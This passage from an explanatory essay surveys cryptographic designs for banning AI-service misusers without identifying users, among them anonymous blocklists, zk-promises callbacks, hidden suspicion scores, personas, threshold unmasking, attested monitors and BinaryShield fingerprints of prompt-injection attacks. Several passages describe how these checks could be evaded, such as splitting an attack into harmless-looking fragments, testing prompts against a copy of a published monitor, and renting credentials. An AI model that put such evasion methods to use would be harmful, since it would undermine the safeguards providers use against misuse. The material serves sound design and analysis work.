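BLAC, a later design by some of the same researchers, has no managers who could betray the user. Each user has a secret number, and every post carries a random number and a tag that the user's software calculates from the secret and the random number. To ban a post's author, the website puts the post's random number and tag on a public list. Anyone who wants to post must prove, in zero knowledge, that their secret doesn't produce any tag on the list.

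In a toy version, the tag is the secret times the random number, modulo 97. A user with the secret 42 posts with the random number 5, so the tag is 210 modulo 97, which is 16. Once the website lists the pair (5, 16), this user can't complete the proof. A user with the secret 12 still can, because 12 × 5 is 60, not 16. In the real version, nobody can reverse the calculation to find the secret.

BLAC's weakness is that its proof grows with the ban list, by 144 bytes per entry in one measurement. A list of 11.4 million entries, the number of bans Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, would require a 1.6-gigabyte proof for every session. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) reduced the server's work so that it grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. It also lets websites combine one another's lists and choose which identity providers to trust. An AI provider could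 use this to enforce another company's bans, but a mistaken ban would then block an innocent user on every service that used the list.

Mistaken bans are also a reason to let providers delete blocklist entries. According to *ShadowBlock* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), deleting one entry in SNARKBlock forces the remaining users to make new proofs. Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day in the first half of 2026, so deletions at that rate would be a constant burden on users. Another system, ALPACA, can cancel a ban but never removes it from the record. Deng and colleagues propose a list from which entries can be removed entirely. They rate their own system best on every measure they chose, so it needs an outside test.

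### A record that the user carries

The simplest blocklists record only whether someone is banned, but moderators often want a milder option, such as a warning or a lower daily limit. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) moves the whole account record, including a reputation score and any ban, to the user's device. The provider holds only a commitment, a scrambled value that fixes the record's contents without revealing them.

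The difficulty is that users have no reason to accept a penalty that arrives after they have left. The system forces them to do so in four steps:

1. With each action, such as an edit to Wikipedia, the user's software gives the provider a random number called a callback and adds it to a list in the record.
2. If a moderator later objects to the edit, the provider posts the callback publicly with an encrypted instruction, such as "subtract 3" or "ban".
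3. The user's software looks up every callback on its list and applies any instruction it finds.
4. Before the next action, the software proves that it has changed the record only as the rules allow, that it checked all open callbacks recently (within the past 24 hours, for example) and that the score is high enough.

A user who ignores a penalty can't produce the proof. The user can't reuse an older copy of the record either, because each version has a nullifier that works only once.

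On an eight-core desktop computer, the proof of good standing took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the setup. Checking one callback in the same step brought the total to 0.7 to 1.1 seconds. The proof message was about 600 bytes, and the server verified it in 2.8 milliseconds. One server handled 268 requests a second, or about 23 million a day. That would be enough for Wikipedia, which receives about 18 edits a second across all its languages. An AI service with a billion sessions a day would need at least 43 servers, a trivial cost for a company that runs large models.

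The software isn't ready for use. *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), the researchers' code page, warns that the program is for performance testing only and is full of security vulnerabilities.

The time limits would also have to be different for AI misuse. If users have to check for penalties only once a day, someone can finish a fast cyberattack between a ban and their next check. The provider could require a more recent check, but users' devices would then have to do more computing.

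Old sessions are a bigger problem, because callbacks expire. Shih and colleagues suggest a 24-hour limit for Wikipedia, where editors make 90 percent of reversals within five hours. An AI provider may take weeks to notice a weapons project, so it may need a longer limit. With a 30-day limit, someone who starts 20 sessions a day would have 600 open callbacks. Checking them all in batches would take roughly three and a half minutes on the researchers' desktop, at about a third of a second each.

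A longer limit also weakens the user's privacy. The device must keep a list of callbacks until they expire, and anyone who seizes the device can use the list to identify the owner's recent sessions. Shih and colleagues warn that this may make their system unsuitable for extremely sensitive uses.

### A hidden suspicion score

Shih and colleagues based their estimates on traffic from Wikipedia and the Stack Exchange forums, not from an AI service. The following example of their method applied to AI is hypothetical, and no one has tested it.

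Suppose every user starts with a hidden suspicion score of 0, and the provider's classifier adds points after each session. Anyone can get ordinary help, but restricted help, such as malware analysis, requires proof that the user's score is below 6. One user asks for restricted help in four sessions.

| Session | Total before | Can the user prove "below 6"? | Points added | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
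| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | No | None | 7 |

The provider reads the text of all four sessions and knows that it gave 0, 2 and 5 points to three of them. It can't learn from the proofs that the sessions came from one person, or that anyone's total is 7. It refuses the request in the fourth session because it sees no valid proof. It can infer that this user has at least 6 points or hasn't checked for penalties, but not which earlier sessions the points came from. Neither the 2 nor the 5 would have been enough alone for a refusal, so the system has combined evidence from several sessions without linking them.

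A dishonest provider could learn more by changing the threshold. If it asked the user in the third session to prove a total below 1, and then a total below 3, the user would fail and then pass, revealing that the total was 1 or 2. If few users had such totals, the provider could guess which sessions belonged together. It could also give one harmless session a huge penalty and watch for a regular customer who suddenly fails the test. Users' software should accept only a threshold that is the same for everyone, which would prevent the first trick. Preventing the second requires limits on penalties or an auditor who checks them.

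The score can justify withholding restricted help even when it is far too low to justify an accusation. If each point triples the odds of misuse, as in the earlier calculation with one misuser in a million, a total of 7 multiplies the odds by 2,187 but raises the probability of misuse to only about 0.2 percent.

A greater weakness is that the score is only a sum and doesn't reflect what the sessions were about. If a misuser splits an attack into fragments that each look harmless, every fragment scores 0 and the total stays at 0. Callbacks offer a partial remedy, because the provider can use them after a session has ended. A monitor that groups similar prompts might find a suspicious cluster a week later, and the provider could then add points to every session in it. The points would reach the people responsible if the callbacks hadn't expired.

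A carried record also lets a provider treat newcomers more strictly, which Sun and colleagues prove it cannot do when every user looks new. In Shih and colleagues' sample program, people with a good reputation can make ten edits a day and everyone else can make one. A regular customer could prove good standing to an AI provider in the same way without the provider recognising them.

### Personas and short-lived aliases

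Complete unlinkability is inconvenient for users who want a model to remember earlier conversations. *Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) builds on zk-promises to let people create as many aliases as they like. Posts under the same alias are linked, but nobody can link two aliases to each other or to their owner. If someone breaks a community's rules under one alias, moderators can ban that person from posting anonymously at all.

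Thomas and colleagues added personas to the messaging services Signal and Slack and say the result is efficient enough to deploy. To avoid delays, the software computes the slow part of each proof in advance, while the user is doing something else.

Shroyer's *Wispy* describes a related design for Signal. The group adds one extra account, and a proxy server posts everyone's anonymous messages through it. The software calculates an alias from the user's secret key and a random number. Reusing the number keeps the same alias, while a new number produces a new one. Enough thumbs-down reactions to a message lower its author's hidden reputation. A banned user can still post under their own name.

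An AI customer could use one persona for questions about an illness and another for tax questions. The provider could keep and study each persona's full history but couldn't combine the two. If it banned one persona, the other would stop working too. Under this design, banning one of the Russian drone programmers' nine accounts would have disabled the other eight, if one person had controlled them all.

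However, a misuser who opens a new persona for each step of an attack leaves the provider with the same scattered sessions as before. Aliases that change on a fixed schedule are harder to exploit. The software would calculate the alias from the user's secret and the date, so all of a person's sessions on the same day would share an alias, which would change the next day.

In the earlier example of weak evidence, 15 suspicious sessions raise the probability of misuse to 93 percent. With daily aliases, this still holds if all 15 take place on one day. If the misuser spreads them evenly over five days, the provider sees five aliases with three sessions each, and the odds of misuse for each alias are only 27 in a million. Daily aliases would therefore help against a cyber attack that lasts hours but hardly at all against months of laboratory work. Monthly aliases would help more, but the man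 who asked 100 medical questions over three months would have about 33 under each alias, which may be enough to identify him.

### One credential per person

All these bans fail if a person can enrol again. Nymble ties each user to a network address, which is easy to change. A stronger system would give every person exactly one credential and let them use it without showing a name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues called this a personhood credential in a 2024 paper. *ZK-AMS* (2026), a design for anonymous admission to online platforms, cites that paper.

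*SyRA* (2025) describes how several issuers can together turn an existing identity, such as a national identity number, into one secret key per person. The key produces a different alias for each context, such as a website, a provider or a date. A single issuer would be risky because identity numbers are short. Nine digits allow only a billion combinations, so the issuer could calculate the key for each one and find out who owns an alias.

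*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) describes a proof that a user's hidden identity is on a list of approved people and not on a list of blocked ones. The provider checking the proof sees a one-time identifier and learns nothing about which identity it belongs to.

Parts of these designs are close to practical use. Proving from passport data that someone is old enough to watch a restricted video can take less than 150 milliseconds. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites the European Union's technical specifications for zero-knowledge proofs in its digital identity wallet. An AI provider that accepted such a wallet would not have to collect passports and risk leaking them.

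These designs still need an issuer to check passports or other identity documents, so the issuer controls who can take part, even though the provider decides what deserves a ban. People without accepted documents can't enrol, and a government that issues credentials can refuse them to its critics. An issuer can also give misusers unlimited credentials by creating them for people who don't exist.

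### Unmasking by several authorities

Police investigating a threat of violence want a name, and none of the designs described so far is meant to provide one. In 1995 Markus Stadler, Jean-Marc Piveteau and Jan Camenisch proposed fair blind signatures, which keep users anonymous unless a judge intervenes. The judge can identify who withdrew the money used in a payment, or help the bank recognise money from a particular withdrawal when someone spends it. The second power would have exposed the kidnapper in the "perfect crime".

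Group signatures let anyone check that a member of a group signed a message, but only a group manager can tell which member. In some versions, the manager can also release a key that exposes everything that member has signed. Tsang and colleagues object that users would then have to worry about whether a manager would judge them fairly, since one complaint could expose all their past signatures.

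Designers can divide the power to unmask users among several authorities, using the same geometry that exposes a customer who spends a credit twice. Each authority holds one point on a line that encodes the unmasking key, so any two of them can calculate the key but one alone can't. With a more complicated curve, designers can require three authorities out of five. If each authority had an independent 10 percent chance of abusing its power or losing its share to a thief, the chance of this happening with at least three of the five would be about 0.9 percent.

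The weak assumption is that the authorities are independent. One law can compel five authorities in the same country, and one software flaw can expose all five if they run the same program. Authorities in different countries would be harder to coerce, but they might disagree about what counts as a crime.

Similar objections defeated key escrow, the storage of encryption keys for government use. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones, and two federal agencies would each hold half of every key. The next year the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the escrow and keep the encryption. The data that let agents find the key had a checksum with only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false data until some passed.

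Attackers can also exploit access that exists for the police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used the lawful-interception function in Vodafone Greece's network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. An AI service that could unmask its users would have the same kind of capability, including over people who chose it because they did not want anyone to be able to identify them.

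Some cryptographers have tried to remove human discretion by designing systems that reveal information only when a user's transactions pass a fixed limit. This method suits payments, where the system can add up amounts exactly. With prompts, a fallible classifier would produce the number that triggers unmasking, so the method is a poor fit.

### Checks in sealed hardware

A monitor in attested hardware could examine a user's whole history without showing it to anyone. No published system does this for an AI service, so this design is also hypothetical. The user's device would keep an encrypted log of past sessions, and the record the user carries would include a hash of the log so that the user couldn't leave anything out. When the user asked for restricted help, the device would check what code the hardware was running and then send it the log. The monitor would read the old sessions together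 with the new request, return only "allow" or "refuse", and delete its copy. Shih and colleagues mention that such hardware could also issue callbacks, though they didn't build this.

Unlike the hidden score, this monitor could detect several harmless-looking steps that together amount to misuse. Azarafrooz's experiment suggests that it should read selected fragments rather than the complete log.

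Users would have to trust the hardware, as in other sealed systems, but whether to publish the monitor's code is a harder problem. If the provider publishes it, users can confirm that the monitor checks only for serious misuse, but attackers can test prompts on a private copy until they find ones that pass. If the provider keeps it secret, users can't tell whether the monitor also checks for political dissent. An auditor could inspect the code on users' behalf, but that would bring back a trusted third party.

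### Fingerprints of harmful prompts

Providers can also share information about attacks without sharing anyone's prompts. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, designed a way to do this between separate AI services at one company, such as Microsoft's chat and business products, where privacy rules prevent the services from exchanging text. It deals with prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions trick a model into breaking its rules. When one service flags a prompt, its software makes a fingerprint:

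1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. It turns the text into an embedding.
3. It reduces each number in the embedding to one bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. It flips some of the bits at random and sends the result to the other services, which look for similar fingerprints in their own records.

A setting α controls the noise. The software keeps each bit with probability e^α ÷ (e^α + 1), so at α = 2 it flips about 92 of the 768 bits (12 percent). At that setting, BinaryShield recognised paraphrased attacks with an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for an older fingerprinting method. With much more noise, at α = 0.25, its score fell to 0.65. In a larger test that hid attacks among up to 100,000 mostly ordinary prompts, it found the right match 79.2 percent of the time, which was 93 percent of the rate for unprotected embeddings.

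The noise protects a whole fingerprint less well than it protects each bit. Someone who suspects what a prompt said can check by making a fingerprint of the guess without noise and comparing the two. If the guess is correct, they would differ in about 92 bits, while Gill and colleagues measured an average difference of 384 bits between random fingerprints. The fingerprint may still hide the prompt from someone who has no idea what it said.

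An anonymous AI service could use such fingerprints to warn other providers about a new jailbreak, since the warning doesn't require an account. The fingerprint identifies a kind of prompt, not a person, so it can help providers refuse requests but not ban users.

### The designs compared

| Design | Can it exclude a misuser? | Can it use several sessions? | Can anyone unmask a user? | Who decides what is misuse? |
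|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy stake | No, it charges for violations | No | No | The provider, with a public count of burns |
| Nymble | For the rest of the day | Only after a ban | The two managers together | The website |
| BLAC and SNARKBlock | Yes, if the person can't enrol again | Past bans; in some related systems, a total of flags | No | Whoever keeps the list |
| Hidden score | Yes, on the same condition | Adds up points but ignores content | Only someone who gets the user's device | The provider, through its classifier |
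| Personas | Yes, from all of a person's personas | Everything within one persona | Not through the cryptography | The moderator or provider |
| Daily aliases | For the day, unless combined with a blocklist | Everything within one day | Not through the cryptography | The provider |
| One credential per person | Makes other bans last | Not by itself | Dishonest issuers, in some designs | The issuer admits people and the provider bans them |
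| Joint unmasking | Yes | Yes, if the authorities open the whole record | Enough authorities together | The authorities or a court |
| Attested monitor | Yes, with a credential | Yes, including content | Someone who breaks the hardware | Whoever approves the code |
| BinaryShield | No | Matches similar prompts | No, but it can confirm a guessed prompt | The service that flags the prompt |

For an AI provider, the most promising design is probably one credential per person combined with a hidden score. Together they make bans last and let suspicion accumulate without exposing anyone's history. The cryptography looks practical, but people would still find ways to misuse or evade the system.

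### Errors, borrowed credentials and small crowds

Classifier errors can lead to unfair bans. If a classifier mistakenly adds 2 points in 1 percent of harmless sessions, an honest user will reach 6 points after about 300 sessions. The provider could let old points expire, but this would also help misusers who are willing to wait. Users could appeal without giving their names. In Shroyer's design, users can prove that they wrote a message by revealing the random number behind it, so they could ask a reviewer to look at one disputed session and keep the others private. However, the reviewer would have no other history from which to judge the user's intentions.

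Misusers can also rent credentials from other people. If each exchange with a model required a proof and each credential allowed ten a day, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would have needed 16,000 credentials for 100 days. Each credential would have to come from a different real person, which makes renting them more expensive than opening false accounts. But unlinkability would hide the fact that many people were using one credential, which a provider can notice with an ordinary account.

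Every condition that users have to prove they meet divides them into smaller groups. If an anonymous service has 1,000 customers and 12 of them hold a credential for advanced biology, any request that requires the credential comes from one of those 12. Bans shrink the group further. Shroyer notes that a malicious moderator could ban honest members of a chat one by one until few possible authors remain. Her design also doesn't prevent users from being identified by their writing style, though she suggests having a language model reword messages.

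Investigators also can't do most of their usual work after a ban unless authorities can open the record. With a hidden score, the provider could stop the same person from getting more help with restricted tasks, but it would not know which earlier sessions to read or which victims to warn.
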